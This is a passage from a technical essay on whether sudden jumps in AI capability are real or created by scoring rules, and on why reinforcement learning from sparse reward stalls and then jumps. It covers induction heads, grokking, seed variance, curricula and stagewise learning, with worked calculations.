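| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

On a 30-step task where every step must be correct and mistakes are independent, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 90% adds three correct steps on average but hardly changes the success rate. Raising it from 90% to 99% adds slightly fewer correct steps, yet the success rate rises by 70 percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in real answers aren't independent, but they found that treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

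A small test exaggerates the apparent jump, because a model with a 0.1% success rate has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 problems. Wide gaps between model sizes can also hide gradual improvement. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had only four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so a graph of the results can't show how performance changed between those two sizes.

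"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by counting how many symbols would have to change to correct each answer. With this score, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When the paper kept the strict score, which counts only fully correct answers, but used many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance.

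The usual score for multiple-choice questions also has a threshold, even though these questions have no long chain of steps. Suppose that, as models grow, the probability they give to the right one of two answers rises from 0.40 to 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60. If a model scores 1 when it prefers the right answer and 0 otherwise, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, here the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, falls from 0.36 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to this score, LaMDA's jumps disappeared. They also created an "emergent" ability in a family of image-processing networks whose errors shrank smoothly with size, by counting an image as correct only if its error fell below a chosen cut-off.

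"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the sudden jumps in ability claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This well-known figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because to judge it we'd need to know how often BIG-Bench uses those rules. It counts the rules under which people had reported jumps. It doesn't show that the other 8% survived rescoring, although later papers sometimes read it that way.

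### What the reply leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly said they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models. An all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters. A 30-step proof with one bad step is invalid, so someone who needs proofs gains little as each step goes from 80% to 90% reliable, but much more as reliability rises further. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability that jumps on a strict score but climbs smoothly on a finer one should still count as emergent. I think that depends on whether we want to know what people can do with the model or what changed inside it.

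Some jumps also remain on finer scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots the scores of saved copies of models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Scores stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score. This is good evidence that the scoring rule didn't create the bend. But loss falls more and more slowly as training continues, so a rise that looks steep when plotted against loss may take a very large amount of extra computing.

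### A circuit that forms quickly

The clearest case of a rapid internal change comes from ordinary pretraining. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Transformers contain attention heads, components that bring information forward from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text.

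In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an attention head in an early layer stores at each word which word came just before it, so "sat" carries the information that it follows "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head uses this information to attend to "sat" and make it more probable as the next word. This works for any pair of words, including random pairs that never occurred together in training.

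To measure how much a model learns from the text in front of it, Olsson and colleagues compared its loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. This score has no cut-off between right and wrong, yet in every model with more than one layer it changed abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, places the change at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training and reports that the gap between the two losses grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. After the change, the probability a model gave to the right token was typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th, up from less than 1.16 times before.

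When Olsson and colleagues altered the networks so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement in learning from context shifted to match. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced this learning. In large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads form at the same time as the improvement occurs, so other circuits may contribute too.

Later experiments on simpler tasks show why the change can come so quickly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer saw two labelled examples and had to label a new one. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the examples instead of among all five it knew. After this improvement, its loss stayed flat until the induction circuit formed, when accuracy rose to 99.99%.

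Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, followed the process mathematically in a simplified two-layer transformer. The network saw a list of items, each with a label, and had to give the label of one of them. They proved that training could change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the network was. In their experiments, three of these accounted for the circuit:

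- one makes each label look back at the item before it
- one makes the final item look for the label that came after the same item
- one turns the label it finds into the output

The circuit needs all three, much as the agent in the key game needs both to grab the key and to push the door. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three change, the loss followed nearly the same curve. They proved that the three develop in a fixed order and that the wait grows with the square of the list's length, so a list twice as long takes about four times as long to master. Their proofs assume continuous training from weights of zero. Under those assumptions, every weight changes smoothly, and the loss drops steeply because several parts start to work together.

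### Grokking and the progress that accuracy hides

A network can also learn its training examples long before it can handle new ones. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of answers for arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, and tested them on the rest. In their most striking example, the network got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of solving new ones until about 100,000 and needed close to a million to solve nearly all of them. They called this delayed success grokking. In DELTA, by contrast, the model had been failing on the training problems themselves.

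The surprising part of this result is the long delay. The rise took up about nine tenths of the run, but it looks abrupt on the usual graph because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, with as much space between 100,000 and a million steps as between 1,000 and 10,000.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for changes during the delay. Their network added numbers and subtracted 113 whenever the total reached 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gave 37. They found that it had learned to represent numbers as positions on circles and to add them by combining rotations. This gave them two ways to follow the method before it showed up in the test results:

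- They kept only the parts of the network's calculation that used the circles. Performance on new problems under this restriction began to improve before ordinary performance did.
- They removed those parts and tested the network on its training problems. Removing them did more and more damage during the plateau, so the network was already relying on the new method.

The network still held its memorised answers, which interfered with the general method on new problems. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favoured the general method because it needed less weight than memorisation. Accuracy on new problems rose quickly once the penalty had removed most of the memorised solution. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve would have thought the learning happened much later than it did. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had worked out the finished network's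 method, which is much harder to do for a large language model.

### Two groups behind one average

Researchers usually train one model at each size. If results depend heavily on chance, such as the random starting weights, a curve through those models can jump at a size that means very little. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 10%, and success becomes more likely as models grow:

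| Model | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| Second | 40% | 42% | 10% |
| Third | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 74% | 90% |

The average score rises by 16 points with each increase in model size, while the most common score jumps by 80 points between the middle two sizes. No single run scores near the averages of 42% and 58% at those sizes. Someone who trains only one model at each size could see the jump at any point, or see the ability appear and then vanish.

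In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size from 200 random seeds, which set a run's starting weights and the order of its data. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs that passed 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually with size.

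These results had one sharp threshold, at three layers, well below the size at which success became typical. No run with fewer layers succeeded, but some with three did. A researcher with one run per size would probably have missed those early successes and overestimated the size the task requires.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. This score is continuous but still harsh, because a single badly predicted digit determines it. Their results on MMLU are better evidence. They replaced the final layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, some still scored near zero while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With more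 than 20%, all of them scored around 25% or above. The 10% runs also formed two groups when they measured ordinary loss. However, much of this "ability" was just answering in the required format, and the copies shared nearly all of their pretraining.

In a third experiment, the networks turned statements into questions. A network that uses the sentence's structure should turn "My unicorn that can sing does move" into "Does my unicorn that can sing move?", while one that just moves the first auxiliary verb would begin with "Can". The training examples of questions fitted both rules. With one mixture of training sentences, greater size made the networks more consistent but not always right. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

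None of these runs involved reward, but they are a reason to be cautious about reward experiments based on one or a few runs, including those that found stages in hide-and-seek.

### When is a jump a phase transition?

Papers on sudden jumps in ability often borrow the term "phase transition" from physics. When water is heated past its boiling point, its density drops abruptly. Physicists call temperature the control parameter and density the order parameter, because density describes the state of the whole system. The comparison with a learning system is useful only if researchers can identify both parameters and show that the change is more than a steep stretch of a smooth curve.

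Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Their measures of vocabulary, including the number of correctly spelled words, changed at the same point in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. They think Schaeffer's objection does not apply to these measures because the measures are continuous. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. If the network gets each letter right 60% of the time, it spells 8% of five-letter words correctly, and at 90% it spells 59% correctly. The count of correct words could therefore rise quickly through the same arithmetic as in the 30-step task.

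Farid (2026) sets a stricter standard in the theoretical work *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, labelling each comparison between language models and physical systems as proved, measured or conjectured. He calls a sudden spike in training loss a bifurcation, a change in the kind of behaviour a system shows, only if someone can show that a parameter has crossed a stability threshold.

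The simplest such threshold comes from gradient descent in a valley with curvature λ, where each update has step size η. Each update multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 1.9, the network overshoots to the other side but ends up 0.9 times as far away, and after 20 updates it is at 12% of its original distance. If ηλ is 2.1, each update takes it 1.1 times as far away, and after 20 it is nearly seven times as far. A small increase in step size therefore turns convergence into divergence, whichever score is used to measure it.

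Even this threshold doesn't apply directly to a real network. Farid found that a small transformer kept training when its steepest curvatures were 5% to 14% above the limit, because the curvature in the direction it moved was at the limit. He also notes that the data and step size usually change during training, so a sudden improvement may coincide with such a change.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, includes finite-size scaling among its tools for studying emergence. In physics, a transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, so researchers compare systems of several sizes and check whether the change becomes steeper in the way the theory predicts. A single steep curve isn't enough for this test, which for a language model would mean repeating the whole experiment at several sizes, with many seeds at each.

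### Two graphs of progress in 2026

The same question arises about AI progress as a whole. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In *AI Capabilities Progress Has Sped Up*, it put the recent rise in the best score at about 15 points a year, and in September 2026 it gave 14 points a year for the period since September 2024. Progress looks much more sudden on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5% for leading models at the benchmark's release in March 2026, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

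Astra appears on both graphs. It scored 167 on Epoch's index, close to the existing trend and 17 points above GPT-5's score from thirteen months earlier. This steady rise is weak evidence that individual abilities grow gradually, because an index can rise steadily while the abilities it measures jump. If twelve abilities each went from 0 to 100 in a different month of the year, their average would rise by about 8 points every month.

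The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that results on one benchmark can change very fast, but three scores from different models aren't enough to locate a threshold. If we treat the scores as probabilities, the odds of success rose from about 0.005 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September. The odds grew roughly threefold a month in both intervals, so a fairly steady process could have produced the apparent leap. Scores also depend heavily on the testing conditions. On the same day, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, and only the first score is suitable for comparing models.

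Neither graph isolates the effect of reward, because the models came from different companies and differed in size, pretraining data, reward training and the amount of computation used per answer. To measure that effect, a developer would have to test one model at each stage of its training, as Feng and colleagues did with ReTool.

### Checks for a claimed threshold

- Rescore the same answers with partial credit or the probability of the right answer.
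- Use enough attempts to tell rare success from none. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of at least one success.
- Plot the result on both ordinary and logarithmic axes, and test more models or saved copies around the jump.
- Train from many random seeds and show every run as well as the average.
- Check whether the data, step size, reward, answer length or testing software changed at the same point.
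- Look for gradual changes inside the network during the plateau, and intervene on them to see whether they matter.
- If the claim is about reward, give the same base model comparable training without it.

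## Why does learning from reward stall and then jump?

A scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a jump, but training by reward can also make the improvement itself stall and then speed up. Policy gradient methods learn from the difference between successes and failures, so a policy that hardly ever succeeds learns slowly, and each gain in its success rate speeds up the next. For a policy with only one adjustable number, we can calculate how long the stall lasts.

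### The simplest plateau

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p, and a single weight θ determines that probability through the S-shaped function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the expected reward is p. A tiny increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. Gradient ascent moves θ in proportion to this slope, and the change in θ then changes p by the same factor again:

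dp/dt = p(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p²(1 − p)²

Here t is training time, in units that depend on the step size. At a success rate of 50%, p grows about 60,000 times as fast as it does at 0.1%. The time needed to get from one success rate to another is the difference between the two values of

F(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 ln( p/(1 − p) )

A policy that starts at 0.1% takes about 905 units of time to reach 1% and 1,013 to reach 50%, but only 13 more to reach 90%. On an ordinary graph this looks like a long failure followed by a breakthrough, although the same smooth equation holds throughout. The wait is roughly 1/p, where p is the starting value, so a policy that starts at 0.01% takes about ten times as long.

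The update rule affects this wait. The natural policy gradient divides the slope by a measure of how strongly a change in the weights affects the policy's behaviour. In this example that measure is p(1 − p), so θ rises at a constant rate and dp/dt = p(1 − p). The wait also changes under imitation, where a trainer shows the policy the right answer every time. In that case θ rises at the rate 1 − p and dp/dt = p(1 − p)².

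| Success rate reached, starting from 0.1% | Ordinary policy gradient | Natural policy gradient | Imitation of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 905 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 1,013 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1,026 | 9.1 | 18.1 |

Time isn't quite comparable across columns, because trainers would choose different step sizes, but the shapes of the curves differ too. On its way to 90%, the ordinary policy gradient spends 97% of its time below 10%, while the natural policy gradient spends about half. The long plateau therefore comes from both the update rule and the difficulty of the task.

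### Rollouts that all fail

These calculations use the average update over unlimited rollouts. With 16 rollouts per prompt and a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. On the other 98.4% of prompts, every answer fails, so GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. The natural policy gradient doesn't change this, because it only rescales the update, which is already zero.

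Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the average update about four times as large while successes are rare, but the update still shrinks in proportion to p.

Such problems are common. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 of its attempts on more than half of the problems in a standard mathematics collection.

Success becomes rare as solutions get longer. If a policy gets each step right half the time, it completes a ten-step solution about once in 1,000 attempts and a twenty-step one about once in a million. Hinton and Nowlan's spike posed the same problem for selection, because only one combination of 20 genes was useful.

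The steps may also share a skill. Suppose one weight determines the chance q of getting each of k steps right, and only a fully correct solution earns the reward. Then

dq/dt = k · qᵏ⁺¹ · (1 − q)²

With ten steps, q grows 28 times as fast when it is at 80% as when it is at 50%. A score with partial credit would therefore also show learning speed up, although less sharply than a score that counts only full solutions. Comparing the two scores distinguishes a real plateau from one that the scoring rule creates.

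### When every decision has to be right

Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, solved a larger model of this problem. A one-layer network, the student, makes T decisions in each episode, such as whether to go left or right. Another network, the teacher, determines which choices are right, but the student's feedback shows only whether all T were right. An untrained student chooses at random, so with 12 decisions it succeeds about once in 4,096 episodes.

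If P is the chance of getting one decision right, the student comes to agree with the teacher at a rate that includes the factor Pᵀ⁻¹. Reward therefore stays flat and then rises rapidly, and the plateau gets longer as T increases. The same network has no plateau when it learns directly from the right answers.

A penalty for failure shortens the stall, because failed episodes then change the weights too. But it weakens the right decisions in those episodes along with the mistakes. A student that gets each decision right 90% of the time fails about three quarters of its 13-decision episodes, and 87% of its decisions in those failed episodes are still right.

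Patel and colleagues mapped the results in a phase diagram, with reward size on one axis and penalty size on the other. They call a region "easy" if training there always ends at the same level of performance, even if that level is poor, as it is in the easy region with the largest penalties. In the "hybrid-hard" region between the easy ones, training can settle at a good level or a poor one, and a student with random starting weights almost always reaches the poor one. The hybrid-hard region shrinks as episodes get shorter and eventually disappears.

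That region ends at a sharp threshold, where a slightly larger penalty can turn eventual success into lasting failure. Learning also slows down as the penalty approaches the threshold, so only small penalties save time.

When a more lenient reward required only some of the student's 13 decisions to be right, the student learned faster at first but finished less accurate, because the reward also reinforced some wrong decisions. Patel and colleagues found the same trade-off in Bossfight, a video game in which the agent dodges projectiles. Agents trained with four lives improved sooner, but agents trained with one life eventually survived better. DELTA's schedule gives partial credit first and the strict reward afterwards, which is one way to speed up early learning without lowering the final standard.

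The model leaves out something important for planning, since the student's decisions don't affect what it sees next.

### How learning one skill can delay another

So far the policy has had only one thing to learn. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) examined what happens when a policy learns several things with shared weights. Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, and each situation calls for a different action. The policy has one weight for each situation and a third that favours the same action in both, so raising the third helps in one situation and hurts in the other.

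If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two situations, and g₁ and g₂ stand for p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂), then

dp₁/dt = 2g₁² − g₁g₂

dp₂/dt = 2g₂² − g₁g₂

Suppose the policy starts at 10% in the first situation and 30% in the second. At first, the second rate rises by about 0.069 per unit of time while the first falls by 0.003, although both situations come up equally often. According to the equations, the first rate drops to about 7% before it starts to recover, by which time the second has passed 80%.

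The policy learns the stronger skill faster because that skill produces more successes to learn from. Those successes also push the shared weight in the wrong direction for the weaker skill, which produces few successes to offset this. Total reward rises, levels off once the policy has mastered the stronger skill, and rises again much later.

Schaul and colleagues found that learning stalls and then jumps only when skills compete for shared weights and the speed of learning depends on current performance. Giving each skill its own network removes the competition. Training by imitation leaves the competition just as strong but produces no plateau, because the policy can learn from a success without first producing one itself. When they increased the number of situations to eight, most runs went through several plateaus, each taking exponentially longer to escape than the one before.

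### The two-chain task

Easy examples might get a policy past its first plateau if they require the same skill as the hard ones. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues proved this for a small transformer in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026).

An example task has two chains, A→B→C→D and E→F→G→H. The model receives the six arrows in an arbitrary order, followed by a starting point such as B, and has to name the end of that point's chain. It can write other points first. The attempt ends when it writes D or H, and if the starting point is B, only D earns a reward.

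A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always solve this task in one step. Its layers carry out a fixed number of rounds of parallel computation, but the number of rounds the task needs grows with the length of the chains. For long enough chains, the model's success rate in one step stays below 100% by at least some fixed amount. The proof also covers models that write any fixed number of steps. It relies on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

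If the model can write as many points as it likes, a single layer is enough. At each step it only has to find the arrow that starts at the current point and write the point at the other end. But the reward doesn't require this method, because a model that mostly wandered back and forth along the correct chain could also reach the right end almost every time, after a very large number of steps.

Unlike in the simplest plateau, successes are plentiful from the start, because a model that wanders at random reaches the right end about half the time. But most of these successes are luck. Suppose each step follows the arrow 80% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random point on either chain. After a jump, both ends are equally likely. One step from the end, following the arrow guarantees success, so the model succeeds 90% of the time. Fifty steps from the end, it succeeds 50.0007% of the time,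 because it will almost certainly jump before it arrives. Rewarding successes from that distance teaches it almost nothing about following arrows.

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved two results about training, for chains of n points:

- Suppose a fixed share c of the examples start within a fixed distance of the end, however long the chains are. The model then learns to follow the next arrow with probability at least 1 − ε, in a time that grows at most in proportion to n²/(cε²). This works from any starting point, including ones much further from the end than the easy examples.
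- Suppose instead that every example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. The model's behaviour then stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n, which makes learning infeasible for long chains.

In the first result, doubling the length of the chains quadruples the time limit, and halving the share of easy examples doubles it. Easy examples teach the model to follow an arrow, which is the only skill hard examples require. The skill carries over to long chains because the model uses the same weights at every point.

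### What the proofs assume

The transformer in the proofs has one layer, and its attention lacks the usual nonlinear step. Training changes only the weights that determine which arrows the model attends to, while the weights that turn arrows into points stay fixed. The model initially treats all points alike. It can write only points, and it can't write the same point twice in a row. Before training begins, it must already be somewhat more likely to follow an arrow forwards than backwards. Reward therefore strengthens a small existing preference, which is closer to elicitation than to learning from nothing.

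The proofs also use exact average updates, as if the model made unlimited attempts, so more attempts would not make training succeed without easy examples. The first result also assumes that no examples start at intermediate distances, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think only their method of proof requires this. In their experiments, learning succeeded with intermediate examples and without most of the other simplifications.

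They then tested language models on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. "Hard-15" means all training problems had difficulty 15, and "Mixed-15" means they were an equal mix of difficulties from 1 to 15.

| Starting model | Training problems | Accuracy on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Hard-15 | 52.9% |
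| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Mixed-15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Mixed-10 | 91.6% |
| Small model pretrained on easier versions of the task | Hard-20 | 43.2% |
| Small model pretrained on easier versions of the task | Mixed-20 | 84.8% |
| Small model pretrained on easier versions of the task | Mixed-17 | 78.7% |

The Mixed-10 model never trained on problems of difficulty 15, yet it did far better on them than the model trained only on that difficulty. Easy problems still helped when every mix had the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest problems, so variety alone doesn't explain the benefit. Training only on very easy problems failed, though.

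Ran-Milo and colleagues write that generalization fails entirely without simple examples. That overstates the language-model results, in which a model still got 52.9% of hard problems right. The experiments support the direction of the theorem, but not the exponential wait.

### Easy problems that don't help

Qu and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with ordinary mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, alone or with 256 easier ones that it already solved about 30% of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then levelled off and ended up solving fewer of them than it did after training on the hard ones alone. Mixing in problems it solved about 60% of the time made the result worse still.

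They also tried training on only two problems, one easy and one hard. When the easy problem was unrelated to the hard one, the model stayed stuck on the hard one. When the two were closely related, the model learned the hard problem, but it needed many more training steps than it did with the hard problem alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise reports that problems a model can already solve provide most of the learning signal, and that learning on the others suffers. This may help explain why trained models in a study by Yue and colleagues solved fewer problems than their base models when both had many attempts.

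The two sets of results are compatible if easy problems help only when they use the steps that the hard ones need. In the two-chain task, an easy example is the last part of a hard one, whereas two competition problems may both involve geometry but share no useful step. DELTA's results fit this explanation, since practice on one related family of puzzles enabled the model to learn the hard family and practice on another did not. Sun and colleagues add that a large mixed collection may contain no natural progression towards some of its hard problems.

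One way around this is to make the hard problem easier. Qu and colleagues gave the model the opening of a human solution and told it to continue. The model then sometimes succeeded, and what it learned also helped it solve the same problem without the opening. This raised the share of hard problems solved within eight attempts by about 13% compared with the mixtures. Rewarding more random word choices made the text increasingly random and made hardly any more problems solvable.

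### The gap between easy and hard

Even when easy and hard problems use the same step, the hard ones may be too much harder for a model to learn next. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied a one-layer transformer that could already carry out each step of a calculation but had to learn which step to apply next. When they trained it on problems of mixed lengths, it learned the short ones first, though nobody had put them in order. Whether it moved smoothly on to the longer ones depended on the ratio between successive lengths.

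The formula for shared skills shows why. If each step is right with probability q, the learning signal from problems with L steps is

L · qᴸ · (1 − q)

| Chance of getting each step right | Signal from 5-step problems | Signal from 20-step problems | Signal from 80-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.05 | under 0.000001 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Short problems provide most of the signal at first. Their signal fades as the model masters them, because little is left to improve. By then the 20-step problems have become useful, and later the 80-step ones do. Huang and colleagues call this handover a relay. Without the 20-step problems, the model has to get from 80% to well above 95% mostly on the fading signal from problems it already usually solves. Its success rate levels off near the top on 5-step problems and stays near zero on 80-step problems,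 until the 80-step rate rises sharply.

Huang and colleagues tested this prediction on multiplication. When the training mixture included every number of digits from the shortest to the longest, models progressed steadily from short numbers to long ones. When the mixture had large gaps, performance on the longer multiplications stayed flat for long periods, then either jumped or never improved. They also proved that beyond a certain length, a nearly random policy gets almost no signal from outcome reward but can still learn by imitating worked solutions.

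### When a curriculum is worth having

A trainer can also deliberately arrange the tasks into a curriculum. In the RL perceptron, the best schedule starts with short episodes and lengthens them as the student improves. But curricula often make little difference in ordinary supervised learning. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation.

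In one model, an agent chooses a number and tries to hit a target. A dense reward keeps changing with distance however far away the agent is, so the agent can learn from every attempt which direction is better. A sparse reward is almost zero unless the agent lands close to the target. In the simplest version, starting six target widths from the target instead of three lengthens training by about a fifth under the dense reward, if training ends once the agent is within a tenth of a width. Under the sparse reward, it makes training more than 100,000 times as long. (The width here includes the spread of the agent's random exploration.) A curriculum that starts with a wide target and narrows it as the agent improves therefore saves little time with a dense reward, but can be essential with a sparse one.

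Vastola and colleagues then added a penalty for effort. Doing nothing now earns more reward than trying and missing, so an agent that starts too far from the target can learn to give up, and it stays that way. Making the target wide enough at the start prevents this, because the reward then slopes towards the target from everywhere. But if the trainer narrows the target too soon, while the agent is still too far away, the agent learns to do nothing after all.

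These results show that one kind of plateau will not end with more training. They don't cover the problem of assigning credit across many steps, because the agent takes only one action per episode.

### Stages that differ in kind

Reward can also level off because the policy has found a simple strategy that works fairly well. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In one setting, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The network typically passed through three stages:

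1. It moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner, but passed through the cheese if it lay on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

Each strategy lasted a long time and gave way to the next fairly quickly. To explain this, Elliott and colleagues extended a theory of Bayesian learning, in which evidence gradually shifts belief from some policies to others. The theory favours the policy with the lowest value of

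n × regret + λ × ln n

Here n is the number of attempts observed so far, and regret is the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible. λ measures a policy's complexity, meaning how precisely its weights must be set to maintain its performance. Because n grows much faster than ln n, a simple policy can lead early before a better but more complex one overtakes it. If the better policy has 0.1 less regret and its λ is 100 higher, it overtakes the simpler one at about 9,100 attempts.

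The measurements matched this prediction. Over 25 runs, average estimates of λ were about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and λ rose quickly whenever regret fell. But when the agent lost less reward for taking longer and the cheese was more often away from the corner, training skipped the second stage.

The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues say that its exact relationship to gradient training is still unknown. They also used a plain policy gradient with no baseline, so slow learning from rare successes could have contributed to the plateaus. The experiment does show that a jump can replace one strategy with another, so an observer who stopped training in the second stage might have concluded that the network's goal was to reach the corner.

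### Predicting the shape of the curve

Several of these conditions can be checked before training starts, by sampling the model on each level of difficulty.

| Condition | Favours a smooth curve | Favours a plateau and a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at the start | Most groups of rollouts contain successes and failures | Successes are rare, or mostly luck |
| What earns a reward | A few steps, or partial progress | Many steps that must all be right |
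| Range of difficulty | Small gaps between levels that use the same steps | Large gaps, or easy problems that use different steps |
| Shared weights | Learning one skill helps with the others | Learning one skill interferes with the others |

ToRL's steady rise in code use fits the first of these patterns because its models often wrote code before training. DELTA's jump fits the second.

During a plateau, it is hard to tell whether a jump is coming, because reward also stays flat when the penalty is too large, when the agent has learned to give up, or when no rollout ever succeeds. One test, based on the simplest equation, is to plot 1/p, where p is the success rate. While p is small, 1/p falls by about 1 per unit of time, so the plot would be a nearly straight line heading for zero at about the time of the jump. An ordinary graph of reward would show no visible change, since a policy that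 starts at 0.1% has reached only 0.2% halfway through the plateau. The test would need thousands of rollouts at each point, because at a success rate of 0.2% even 1,000 rollouts contain only about two successes.
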